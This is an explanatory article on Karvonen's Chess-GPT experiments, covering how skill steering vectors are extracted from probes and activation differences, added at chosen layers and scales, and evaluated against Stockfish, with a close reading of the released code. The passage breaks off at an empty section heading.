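# Skill steering vectors in chess-playing language models, tested in games against Stockfish

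## The chess models, the engine and the question being tested

A skill steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the internal state of a chess-playing language model to make it play better or worse. The model learned chess only from written game records, and its training did not reward winning. Researchers obtain the vector by taking the difference between the model's internal state during strong players' games and its state during weak players' games. They add or subtract this vector while the model plays, and count the points it scores over thousands of games against a chess engine. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports the central experiment of this kind, on two small models called Chess-GPT.

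The work grew out of research on the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on randomly generated Othello games and found that its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, represented the state of the board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear classifier could recover the board state from them. The same techniques gave poor results on a model trained on human Othello games. Karvonen suspected that 132,921 human games were too few and turned to chess, where billions are available. Unlike random games, human games also involve players of differing strength.

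### Learning chess from text

Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a standard text format. For example, "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White moved a knight to f3. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can take such a string and output a probability for each possible next symbol. In Chess-GPT, the symbols are single characters. After "1.e4 e5 2.N", a good model puts most of its probability on "f", because the knight usually goes to f3. Training compares the model's prediction with the character that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that character more probable, and repeats this billions of times.

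Karvonen downloaded 16 million games, about 6.5 billion characters, from the public database of Lichess, a free chess site. The average rating per game was 1690, and most games fell between 1550 and 1900. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the mean Lichess rating as 1525, with a tenth of players above 2000, so the games Karvonen used are a little above the site's average. Chess-GPT's training data therefore consists mostly of games by decent online amateurs, including their blunders.

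The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Both were trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The published settings (600,000 steps, each on 100 strings of 1,023 characters) come to about 61 billion characters, or about nine passes through the dataset. PGN needs only 32 distinct characters. Karvonen notes in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, that using the 50,257-entry vocabulary of a standard language model would have added 25 million parameters. The smaller model trained in 72 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

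The model is given the record of the game so far and writes characters until they form a move. The opponent's reply is then added to the record, and the process repeats. The model receives no board or list of permitted moves, so it can write an illegal move. The legal move rate, the share of attempted moves that the rules allow, is 99.6% for the 8-layer model and 99.8% for the 16-layer one. Memory of particular games can't explain this, because Karvonen sampled 100 of the model's games at random and found that every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn. The larger model appears to track the pieces, since linear classifiers could identify the contents of a square from its activations with 99.6% accuracy. Its window of 1,023 characters holds about 92 turns, so in longer games the earliest moves are cut off.

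### Why a move predictor should estimate strength

Chess-GPT's input contains moves but no player ratings. Its training objective still gives a reason to expect a model like this to estimate how good the players are.

Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. To measure how much this matters for prediction, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions of a network called Maia, each on players from one 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1900. Each version predicted best at or near its own band. The version trained on 1100-rated players reached 50.8% accuracy on players rated just above that, while the version trained on 1900-rated players reached 46% on 1100-rated players. The two versions picked the same move in 65% of positions. Knowing the players' strength can thus improve accuracy by several percentage points. That is a large gain in this field, where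 *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), set a new record of 57.1% by improving on the previous best by 1.2 points. Their model, Maia-3, takes both players' ratings as input.

A model without that input has to work with probabilities. The best available forecast is an average over possible strengths, each weighted by how likely it is given the game so far:

P(next move | game so far) = Σ P(next move | game so far, strength) × P(strength | game so far)

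where the sum runs over the possible strengths. Take some invented numbers. A pawn is there for the taking, but it is a trap; weak players take it 60% of the time and strong players 10%. If the earlier moves make it 80% likely that the player is weak, the right forecast for the capture is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. If they make it only 20% likely, the forecast falls to 20%. A model that gives one fixed figure in both games will predict worse, and training will push it towards using the evidence.

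The moves of a game seem to carry some evidence of the players' skill, though it is imprecise. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a network on Lichess games to estimate the players' ratings. Its average error was 239 points from moves alone, compared with 346 for always guessing the mean, and fell to 182 when clock times were added. The network had the advantage of processing each game in both directions, whereas Chess-GPT processes only the moves already played.

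Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues more generally that to predict how a text continues, a model has to infer what sort of author is likely to have written it. His toy experiment is similar in design to the chess experiment. He generated 10,000 short documents by three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets. He trained a small network on the documents without labelling the authors. A linear classifier could then recover the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth symbol with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type documents, the network imitated that type of author, producing A-type statements 89% of the time.

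### Imitation and ability

If Chess-GPT estimates how strong the players are and continues the game at that level, it should play weak moves in a game that looks weak, even if it could play better ones. Its results would then reflect both the skill of the player it is imitating and its own chess ability.

Karvonen's second blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, draws a comparison with GPT-3, an early large language model. When asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, GPT-3 answered two. It was predicting how a page containing that question would continue, but sceptics took such answers as proof that it understood nothing. When a user added an instruction to respond to nonsense with "yo be real", GPT-3 could pick out the nonsense questions well enough, so it had an ability that the original prompt hadn't elicited. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues,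 2026) offers more direct evidence from chess, reporting that a model set to play like a novice retains knowledge that its moves don't show.

A model trained to imitate chess players can become stronger than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained 50-million-parameter models on PGN characters, much like the larger Chess-GPT, but used only games by players below a rating ceiling. Models with a ceiling of 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500. This happened only at low temperature, a setting that makes the model choose its most probable move nearly every time instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probability. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their most common choice is often sound, and a model that always picks it avoids many of their individual errors. Zhang and colleagues also prove, for an idealised case, that an imitator cannot beat the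 best of the players it learned from unless the temperature is lowered. A model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature, probably because their mistakes were less varied.

If the imitation argument is right, lowering the model's estimate of the players' skill should make its play worse, but a model imitating 1200-rated players won't necessarily perform at 1200 itself.

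### The residual stream and the steering equation

The natural place to change that estimate from outside is the residual stream, a running vector that passes through all the layers of a transformer. In Chess-GPT, this vector has 512 numbers at each character of the game record. Each layer takes the vector x, computes f(x), and passes on x + f(x). The final vector determines the probabilities for the next character. Anything the model has computed about the board or the players must be in those 512 numbers for a later layer to use it. Karvonen found that a linear classifier could use these numbers to tell weak players from strong ones.

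Since the layers themselves work by addition, an experimenter can add something too:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the skill vector, also 512 numbers long, and α is a single number that sets how far the vector moves the state. A positive α moves the state towards the pattern found in strong players' games, and a negative α moves it towards the pattern found in weak players' games. The learned weights inside the layers don't change. Karvonen added αv to a constant term that a layer already contributes, which has the same effect and needs no extra computation. This shifts the state at every character of the game record.

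Suppose a later layer measures strength by taking the dot product of the stream x with some direction w (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing). Steering adds αv to x, so the result changes from w·x to w·x + α(w·v), a shift of the same amount in every position. The same applies to every other direction that a later layer uses. If u is the direction for some unrelated property, the dot product with u shifts by α(u·v), which is zero only when u and v are at right angles, and nothing guarantees that they are.

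### Rating points and a fixed opponent

The usual measure of chess strength is the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings have a meaning, and the meaning is an expected score. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 400-point advantage gives 10/11, or about 0.91. Turned round, the formula converts a match result into a rating difference:

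R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

Without steering, the 16-layer Chess-GPT scored 64% against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish, which Karvonen rates at roughly 1300. A 64% score corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points, so the model's rating on this scale is about 1400. The relation between score and rating is not linear, so equal gains in percentage points can represent quite different gains in strength. Going from 50% to 55% is worth 35 rating points, while going from 90% to 95% is worth 130.

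The model's 1400 is some 300 points below the 1,690 average of its training games, but the two ratings aren't directly comparable. They come from different pools of players, and Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, instead of plain Elo. Karvonen mentions a common belief that Lichess ratings run a few hundred points higher than those of other sites, which could account for most of the gap.

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine that Monroe and colleagues describe as generally considered the strongest available, and it has settings that weaken it to an amateur's level. At a fixed setting, its strength stays the same across games and opponents. A model can therefore play thousands of games against it with the vector and thousands without, and any difference in score beyond chance must come from the vector.

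It is still unclear what the vector did, because the direction v is the average difference between strong and weak players' games, which includes things that accompany skill without being skill. Karvonen conceded in his first post that even the classifier might be detecting a feature that is only correlated with playing strength. Adding a vector that made the model write fewer illegal moves could raise its score without improving its judgement of a position, and adding an arbitrary vector of the same size might also help. The experiment therefore has to settle whether the model wins more games when the skill direction is added and whether skill is the reason, which is harder to establish.

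## Extracting a skill vector from game records

Karvonen extracted skill vectors from Chess-GPT in two ways. The first was to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes strong players from weak ones using the residual stream, and take the vector from its weights. The second was to take the difference between the model's activations on strong and weak players' games, which requires no classifier. With both methods, the vector depends on which games are used and where in each game the activations are measured. The paper describes these choices briefly, and most of the remaining details are in the accompanying code, *chess_llm_interpretability*.

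### Selecting the games

The games come from a Lichess file of about 300,000 games played in January 2016. Chess-GPT trained on games from June 2016 and May 2017, so these games were not in its training data.

A notebook in the released code filters the file, keeping games whose records have at least 365 characters, the median length, and cutting each record to that length. This removes half the games, including those that ended in an early resignation or a quick checkmate. The notebook then counts the moves in each shortened record and drops the games below the 25th percentile. Because the records are now equally long, a low count means that the moves take more characters to write, although Karvonen's comment describes these games as too short. A pawn move such as "e5" takes two characters, while a queen capture with check such as "Qxf7+" takes five, so the filter tends to remove games with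 many captures and checks. Over 110,000 games remain, all fairly long and probably a little quieter than average.

Each game gets its label from White's rating alone. The notebook also sorts the games by Black's rating, but the code that extracts the vectors doesn't use that sorting.

The code reads the residual stream at the full stops in the record. PGN has a full stop after each turn number, just before White's move, so at "26." the model is about to predict White's 26th move, and an estimate of White's strength could help. Karvonen also read only at White's turns to keep the point of view constant, because Chess-GPT represents a piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as white or black. In his first post, he reported that a board probe that read only White's turns identified 99.2% of squares correctly, compared with 86% for one that read every turn and had to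 distinguish white from black. Reading only at White's turns leaves open whether the skill vector represents White's strength or the strength of the player to move, since White is always the player to move at these characters.

Reading starts at the 26th full stop, because the first moves of a game reveal little about the players' strength, and ends at the last full stop that all the games have in common. Karvonen gives the range as turns 25 to 35, but at about 11 characters per turn, 365 characters hold only about 33 turns. With the released settings, the range is roughly turns 26 to 33, or eight positions per game.

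### Training the probe

Karvonen first tried to predict White's exact rating with a probe, which estimates the rating by multiplying each of the 512 numbers in the residual stream by a learned weight and adding up the results. Its average error was 150 points. As a baseline, he trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised model, which has the same architecture as Chess-GPT but has learned nothing about chess, and the average error was still only 215 points. Most of the players' ratings lie in a narrow band, so even a poor estimate is rarely far off, and Karvonen concluded that this made the baseline look deceptively good.

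The untrained model's error of 215 points is about what one would get by guessing the average rating every time. Two-thirds of the players in the filtered games have ratings between about 1550 and 2050. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 260 points, and a constant guess would be wrong by about 205 on average. Going from 215 to 150 reduces the error by 30%. Omori and Tadepalli's purpose-built network achieved a similar reduction, 31%, from moves alone. By that standard, Chess-GPT's residual stream holds a respectable estimate of strength. The large remaining error has much to do with how little one can learn about players' strength from eight or so positions in a game between amateurs.

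For a clearer test, Karvonen switched to a probe that distinguishes between two groups. The notebook divides the games into six equal groups by White's rating and uses only the lowest and highest for the probe. These groups contain players rated below 1550 and above 2050 in the paper, but the limits were 1516 and 2029 in the first post. The limits depend on which games pass the filter, which may explain the change. The lower group is "weak" only in a relative sense, since the average Lichess player is also rated below 1550.

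Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The most accurate probe for each model scored as follows:

| Model | Trained | Randomly initialised |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

The groups are of equal size, so guessing would give 50%.

These figures probably reflect the same knowledge as the error of 150 points, though they look much better. If both the ratings and the probe's errors follow bell curves, a probe that reduces the average error from 215 to 150 points should place about 92% of players from the top and bottom sixths on the correct side of the middle. The new task is easier because it leaves out the middle two-thirds of players, who are hard to classify. The 90.5% accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well the probe could distinguish a 1700 player from a 1900 player, which Karvonen calls intrinsically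 difficult.

The probes on untrained models seem to reach 70% accuracy by using features of the text that differ between strong and weak players' games but require no understanding of chess. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, because each character and each place in the record has its own random vector. At the 26th full stop, for instance, a probe could detect how many characters the first 25 turns took up, which depends on the number of captures and checks. Karvonen also found that the probes on untrained models became more accurate in deeper layers, but could not explain why.

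In the trained models, the estimate develops gradually. The tests in *chess_llm_interpretability* list the accuracies to expect from a short training run on the 8-layer model, for strength and for the contents of the squares:

| Layer | Strength | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 66.3% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 64.1% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
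| 7 | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 87.8% | 96.1% |

In the first three layers, probes predict the players' strength no more accurately than they do in an untrained model. Their accuracy rises steeply in layers 4 and 5, before the board representation is complete, and peaks in the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the players' strength in parallel with the board state and candidate moves, and that the strength estimate influences which move it chooses in the final layers. The accuracies fit this account but don't test it, because a probe can detect information that later layers don't use.

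Karvonen compares this finding to a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A linear classifier trained on only 232 labelled examples could then predict from the network's internal state whether a review was positive, more accurately than any previous system.

### From probe to vector

The two-class probe has two sets of 512 weights, w_low and w_high. It computes a score for each class by taking the dot product of the weights with the residual stream x, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

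P(high) = exp(w_high·x) / (exp(w_low·x) + exp(w_high·x))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(w_high·x) gives

P(high) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_high − w_low)·x))

The two sets of weights matter only through their difference, and this difference is the skill vector:

v = w_high − w_low

If the high score exceeds the low score by 1.39, for example, the probe gives an 80% probability that White is strong. Adding αv to the residual stream increases the gap between the scores by α(v·v). Since v·v is always positive, a positive α always moves the probe towards "strong". Karvonen also tried adding w_high alone and subtracting w_low alone. Each made the model play better, but doing both at once worked best.

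A vector that changes the probe's output won't necessarily change Chess-GPT's play, because the model's layers have their own weights and don't use the probe's. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* explains why Karvonen expected the vector to work anyway. To give strong players a large score, the high-skill weights must have the same signs as the activations for strong players. The weights should then point in roughly the same direction as the model's own representation of strong play. The directions won't match exactly, because a classifier also uses its weights to cancel out unrelated variation in the activations.

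### Contrastive activations

The second method avoids this complication. Karvonen took it from work in 2023 by Nina Rimsky and colleagues and by Andy Zou and colleagues, who used it on larger language models. The vector is the difference between two averages:

v = μ_strong − μ_weak

where μ_strong is the average residual stream at the chosen full stops in the strong group's games, and μ_weak is the same average for the weak group. Each layer has its own pair of averages and so its own vector.

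An invented example with three numbers in place of 512 shows what each method picks up. Call the numbers s, p and q. Let p rise with the number of pieces left on the board, and q with how far the pawns have advanced. Let s rise with White's apparent strength, but also with q, so that the two are mixed together. Here are four games, each read once:

| Game | s | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
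| Strong B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Weak C | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Weak D | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The strong average is (3, 2, 2) and the weak average is (1, 1, 2), so the contrastive vector is (2, 1, 0). The pawn component is zero because pawns have advanced equally far on average in the two groups. But strong players in this example have more pieces left at the time of measurement, so adding the vector would shift the model's count of the pieces along with its estimate of White's strength.

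A probe could give a different result. It can't classify the games by s alone, since s is 2 in both B and C. But s − q is +1 in both strong games and −1 in both weak ones, so the weights (1, 0, −1) classify them perfectly. Steering with these weights would leave the piece count unchanged but lower q, even though q has the same average in strong and weak players' games. The weight on q helps the probe by removing variation in s that is unrelated to skill, but in a steering vector it only distorts the model's representation of the pawns.

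This could be why contrastive vectors worked better than probe vectors in all of Karvonen's skill-steering tests, though usually only slightly. He did not investigate the cause of the difference.

The two kinds of vector also differ in length. Karvonen rescaled the probe vectors to length 1 before multiplying them by the scale α. He left the contrastive vectors at their original length, which gave slightly better results. A scale of 0.1 therefore adds a vector of a different length in each method.

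Vectors from neighbouring layers overlap because each layer passes on what it received. By default, the released script measures every layer in the unmodified model. An optional "cascade" mode accounts for the overlap by measuring the averages at each later layer with the vectors for earlier layers already added.

### A sum in place of an average

The script that computes the contrastive vectors, caa.py, does not quite follow the formula above. For each game, it adds up the residual stream over all the chosen full stops. It then adds up these totals across the games in a group and divides by the number of games. To get the average per position, it would also have to divide by the number of positions in each game. If that number is T, the script's vector is

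v_script = T × (μ_strong − μ_weak)

Every game contributes the same number of positions, so the vector's direction is correct and only its length is affected. With 365-character records, T is about 8.

In the invented example, reading each game at eight positions with the same values would turn the vector (2, 1, 0) into (16, 8, 0). At a scale of 0.1, steering would add (1.6, 0.8, 0), which is 80% of the distance from the average weak state to the average strong one. With a true average, the same scale would add (0.2, 0.1, 0), or 10% of the distance. Anyone who follows the paper's description and averages over positions as well as games would need a scale of about 0.8 to match a stated scale of 0.1.

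Even a stated scale of 0.1 may therefore amount to most of the gap between the groups, and Karvonen's best settings apply the vector at several layers. This assumes that the same version of the script produced the vectors used in his matches. There is some reason to doubt that, because the released code includes only one contrastive vector, for layer 12 of the 16-layer model, and its file name has a different format from the names the script now produces, so an earlier version probably created it.

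The number of games is also uncertain. Karvonen states that he used 2,000 high-skill and 2,000 low-skill games, but the script in *chess_llm_interpretability* limits the two groups to 2,000 games in total, which would mean about 1,000 of each. A comment in the script refers to summing more than 30,000 activations. At eight positions per game, 4,000 games would give 32,000 activations, while 2,000 would give only 16,000, so Karvonen may have lowered the limit after producing his results. The comment could also date from a time when the records were longer.

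Halving the number of games would increase the random error in the averages by about 41% (a factor of √2). Whether this matters depends on how much the error changes the vector's direction. Another notebook in the released code computes the cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point in the same direction) between the layer-12 vector and a vector whose file name indicates 20,000 games. The released copy doesn't include the result. The current script saves the number of strong and weak games with each vector, so the published file might contain those counts.

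### What else separates strong games from weak ones

Subtracting averages removes whatever the two groups have in common and keeps everything else. If the model represents each property of a game as a direction in the residual stream and adds these directions together, the contrastive vector is

v = Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂ + Δ₃u₃ + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the directions for the various properties, and each Δ is the difference in that property's average value between the groups. White's strength is one term in the sum. A cleaner comparison would use pairs of texts that are identical except for the property of interest, but this isn't possible with skill, since a stronger player's game consists of different moves.

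If the model represents the opponent's strength, the vector is certain to include that too. Chess sites usually pair players with similar ratings, so a strong White player mostly faces a strong Black player. Adding the vector may therefore raise the model's estimate of both players' strength. In a match, the model would then predict good moves for its own side and better replies from the engine.

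Because the pairing isn't perfect, players at the top of the rating range will on average face somewhat weaker opponents, and players at the bottom somewhat stronger ones. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 260, White's average rating in the highest sixth is about 390 points above the overall average. If Black's is 80% as far above it (an invented figure), White has an advantage of 78 points, and the Elo formula gives an expected score of 61%. In the lowest sixth, White's expected score is 39%. By turn 26, White will therefore be ahead more often in the strong group than in the weak group. Some of the vector could then represent having the better position, which is a result of playing well, and adding that part won't necessarily improve the model's next move.

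Even when opponents are equally matched, weak players' games may reach turn 26 with fewer pieces or a more lopsided material balance than strong players' games, because weak players leave pieces unprotected and lose them. The filter on characters per move removes some of the games with the most captures, but it applies the same threshold to everyone, so the groups may still differ in material.

The vector may also reflect the opening, because the model still has the complete record at turn 26, including the first moves. If strong players choose the Sicilian Defence more often, the vector will contain part of the model's representation of the Sicilian. It could also encode whether the opening was familiar. The probe later classified nearly all games that began with random moves as weak, and a detector of unfamiliar openings would have done the same.

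The time control, or how long players have for their moves, also affects the quality of play. Lichess games range from one-minute "bullet" games to games lasting an hour or more, and the site keeps separate ratings for different speeds, but the notebook mixes them. If one group contains more fast games, the vector will also reflect the difference between hurried and careful play. Even at the same rating, a player may make quite different mistakes in fast and slow games.

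The probe can have these problems too, since its training rewards anything that helps tell the groups apart. The comparison with untrained models shows that the probe's accuracy depends on something the model learned. That could be an estimate of skill, but it could also be a good representation of the board from which a classifier can work out who is probably stronger. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports a stricter test of a probe on a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. That probe detects pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing the king, and is compared with an untrained model, a "bitboard" baseline that uses only the positions of the pieces, and a random-label baseline. Karvonen's paper doesn't give a bitboard baseline for player strength, which would show how much of the 90.5% a classifier could achieve from the positions of the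 pieces alone.

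## Adding the vector to the model: layers, scale and legal moves

Steering with a finished vector takes one addition per layer. Choosing which layers to change, and by how much, is harder. Depending on those choices, the same vector can have no effect, improve the model's play or reduce its output to random characters.

### Putting the vector in the bias

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier characters, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the state at each character separately. The MLP's last step adds a bias, a list of 512 constants that the model learned in training. If x is the residual stream before the MLP, h the MLP's intermediate result, W its final matrix and b the bias, the layer passes on x + Wh + b. Adding the skill vector to this gives

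(x + Wh + b) + αv = x + Wh + (b + αv)

Replacing b with b + αv therefore has exactly the same effect as adding the vector while the model runs. An experimenter can make the change once, save the model and run it like any other, with no extra computation per move. Steering five layers of the 16-layer model this way changes only 2,560 of its 50 million parameters.

Steering is equivalent to changing a bias only because it adds the same vector at every character. Karvonen measured the vector at the full stops before White's moves, in a window he gives as turns 25 to 35, but steering adds it throughout the game record, including the opponent's moves. A 40-turn game has about 440 characters, and only about eight of them are full stops of the kind he measured.

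Karvonen also took no measurements at most of the characters in the model's own moves. At the full stop in "26.", where Karvonen did measure, the model predicts the first character of its move, perhaps "N" for a knight. It then predicts the destination square from its states at "N" and at the next letter. Steering relies on the direction having much the same meaning at these unmeasured characters as at the full stop.

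The engine supplies the opponent's moves, but shifting the model's states at the characters of those moves can still affect its play. When the model chooses its next move, attention in the later layers draws on the states at earlier characters, which the vector has already shifted. The whole game so far then looks more like strong play, probably on both sides. Karvonen observed that steering stayed effective at all stages of the game, but he doesn't break the results down by stage.

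A vector added in the last layer can do much less, because no attention or MLP follows. Apart from a final rescaling, it adds a fixed amount to the score of each of the 32 possible characters. This might make the model write "x", the symbol for a capture, more often, but it can't favour good captures over bad ones. Any improvement in judgement has to come from vectors added in earlier layers.

### The best settings

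Karvonen numbers the layers from 0, so layers 4–7 are the last four of the 8-layer model and layers 11–15 the last five of the 16-layer model. His best settings for contrastive vectors were:

| Model | Aim | Layers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Strengthen | 4–7 | 0.1 |
| 16 layers | Strengthen | 11–15 | 0.1 |
| 8 layers | Weaken | 3–7 | −0.2 |
| 16 layers | Weaken | 1–15 | −0.1 |

In the 8-layer model, the strengthening range starts at the layer where the skill probe's accuracy first passes 80%. Earlier layers contain less information about skill, so there is less for a vector to change.

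The additions accumulate in the residual stream, which is why Karvonen found that the scale should decrease as the number of layers increases. Multiplying the scale by the number of layers gives a rough measure of the total addition, which is 0.4 and 0.5 for strengthening the two models and 1.0 and 1.5 for weakening them. If the released script produced these vectors, a scale of 0.1 covers about 80% of the gap between the average weak and strong states. Five identical vectors at that scale would add up to four times the gap, but the real total is probably smaller because vectors from different layers only partly align.

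Weakening uses more layers and a larger total push than strengthening. Karvonen doesn't explain this, but a search for the lowest win rate will favour any disturbance that weakens play and leaves the moves legal, even if it has nothing to do with skill. When the aim is to strengthen play, such a disturbance lowers a setting's win rate. In the 16-layer model, the weakening range begins at the second layer, which probably has no usable estimate of skill yet, so a vector from there may mostly reflect surface features of the text.

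Vectors derived from the probe needed different settings:

| Model | Aim | Layers | Scale | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Strengthen | 5–7 | 0.6 | 24.7% |
| 16 layers | Strengthen | 13–15 | 2.5 | 42.2% |
| 8 layers | Weaken | 5–7 | −1.2 | 3.8% |
| 16 layers | Weaken | 7–15 | −1.1 | 7.9% |

The strengthening results come from randomised boards, where the first 20 moves are random, and Karvonen's caption places the weakening results on normal boards.

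The scale of 2.5 here can't be compared directly with the scale of 0.1 in the first table, because Karvonen rescaled only the probe vectors to length 1. If a contrastive vector had length 25, scaling it by 0.1 would add a vector of the same length as scaling a probe vector by 2.5. Even then, the effects could differ because the two vectors point in different directions.

Karvonen states that contrastive vectors always worked better. The strengthening results fit this, since contrastive vectors reached win rates of 31.3% and 43.2% on randomised boards, but the weakening results don't. On normal boards, contrastive vectors lowered the win rates to 5.5% and 11.9%, so the probe vectors weakened both models more. The caption may be wrong, though. On randomised boards, contrastive vectors lowered the win rates to 3.6% and 5.9%, so his statement would also hold for weakening if the probe figures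 came from randomised boards.

Karvonen did not search the settings exhaustively, but he found that steering worked across a range of them. He reported the best result for each case, which tends to make the method look somewhat better than it is. File names in an analysis notebook in *chess_llm_interpretability* suggest that he also tried other pairs of rating groups and a later starting turn for the measurements.

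### Too little and too much

Adding the vector at a small scale may leave the model's choice of move unchanged. As an invented example, suppose the model gives a weak move a score of 3 and a better move a score of 2, and adding the vector at scale α raises the better move's score by 4α. At α = 0.1, the better move scores 2.4, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring move still plays the weak one. At α = 0.3, the better move scores 3.2 and the model plays it instead.

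A large steering vector can shrink everything else in the stream. GPT-style transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each computation, so making one component larger makes the others smaller. If the stream has length 10 and steering adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, rescaling leaves the original contents, including the model's representation of the board, at 71% of their former size. A vector of length 50 leaves them at 20%. Karvonen found that an excessive scale made the model write illegal moves and then random characters.

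Karvonen therefore required the steered model to make over 98% legal moves, whether he was strengthening or weakening it. Without steering, the larger model makes 99.8% legal moves and the smaller one 99.6%, so this limit allows up to ten times as many illegal attempts from the larger model and five times as many from the smaller. These can add up over a full game. Karvonen's paper doesn't give the legal move rate for each setting.

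The legal-move criterion excludes models that have stopped playing chess, but a model with milder damage could still meet it. A model that makes small errors in tracking the position might still write legal moves while overlooking that a bishop attacks its queen. It would lose more games, and this damage would look like the drop in skill that the weakening vector was meant to cause.

### Side effects on the board representation

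Karvonen tested this kind of confusion more directly by deleting single pieces from the model's internal representation of the board. The intended change in this test is exact, so any other change is a side effect.

He first found the model's most probable move, say a pawn move from c2 to c3. He then took the weights that a linear probe uses to detect a pawn on c2 and subtracted them, suitably scaled, from the residual stream. The text of the game stayed the same. Finally, he drew five moves from the edited model and checked whether they would be legal if the pawn weren't there. Over 5,000 positions, the legal move rates were:

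| Model | Actual board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited models do badly in the last column mostly because they keep moving the deleted piece, which the edit largely stops. The fall on the actual board is partly due to the edit working, since an edited model will sometimes move another piece to the square it now treats as empty.

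The side effects appear in the remaining 8% to 10% of moves, which are illegal even on the edited board, and in the probe's readings of other squares. After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probe no longer detected it, but the other white pawns also became less distinct. One would expect this if the directions for pawns on different squares overlap, because subtracting one would also reduce the others.

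A skill vector could blur the model's representation of the board in the same way. Karvonen also scaled the board vectors to length 1, and his best scales were 1.5 and 2.0, applied at four or five layers. The probe-derived skill vector for the 16-layer model was added at a scale of 2.5 at three layers, which is a change of similar size. The skill vector may also overlap with more of the board representation, since it can include differences in material between the two groups of games.

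Much of the error in the board edits seems to come from using one scale for every position. When Karvonen tried a range of scales for each move and kept the best, about 98% of moves were legal. That figure is an upper bound, because it depends on choosing the scale after seeing the result, and trying several scales also gives the model more chances to produce a legal move by luck.

He also tried to calculate a suitable scale in advance. If p is the probe's weight vector for the piece, x the residual stream and v the vector to subtract, then the scale s that brings the probe's score to a chosen target t satisfies p·(x − sv) = t, which gives

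s = (p·x − t) / (p·v)

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen reports that adjusting the scale to reach a target of −10 worked well but was still 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a fixed scale. Methods based on gradient descent and vector projection didn't beat plain addition either. He reports no such adjustment of the scale for skill, so the vector pushes a game that already looks strong as far as one that looks weak.

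### One scale for a whole game

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, studied how the right scale changes during a game. Their experiment also edits the board, not skill, and uses a different model, a 12-layer transformer whose input gives each move as a starting square and a destination square, such as "e2e4". At each of the first 25 moves of 500 games, they deleted the piece the model was about to move, using scales from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They then added up the probability the model gave to legal continuations on the edited board.

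With a suitable scale, such as 0.3, this came to 92%, much like Karvonen's result. But the range of workable scales was narrow and depended on the move number. For move x, its centre was approximately

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

The first move is an exception because it needs a larger scale, and almost any scale above that also works. The formula then gives 0.39 for move 2, 0.33 for move 3, 0.31 for move 4 and 0.30 for move 5. Almost all the decline happens within a few moves, and a constant scale of 0.3 stays close to the centre for the rest of the 25 moves.

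The range also narrows as the game goes on, which may matter more for a constant skill vector. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that later states contain finer detail, which a large intervention can overwrite. If skill vectors behave similarly, a scale that is safe in the opening could damage play later, and Karvonen's games can last well beyond the 25 moves tested here. Averaging the legal move rate over all moves might hide this damage, since the many safe early moves would raise the average.

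However, a skill vector may need less precision than a board edit. Deleting a piece has to change how the model treats one square without disturbing the other 63, while steering for skill only has to shift the balance between moves the model might already play. The scales don't transfer between the experiments, because Davis and Sukthankar express theirs relative to the size of the model's rescaled activations, whereas Karvonen uses a plain multiplier.

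### What a good direction contributes

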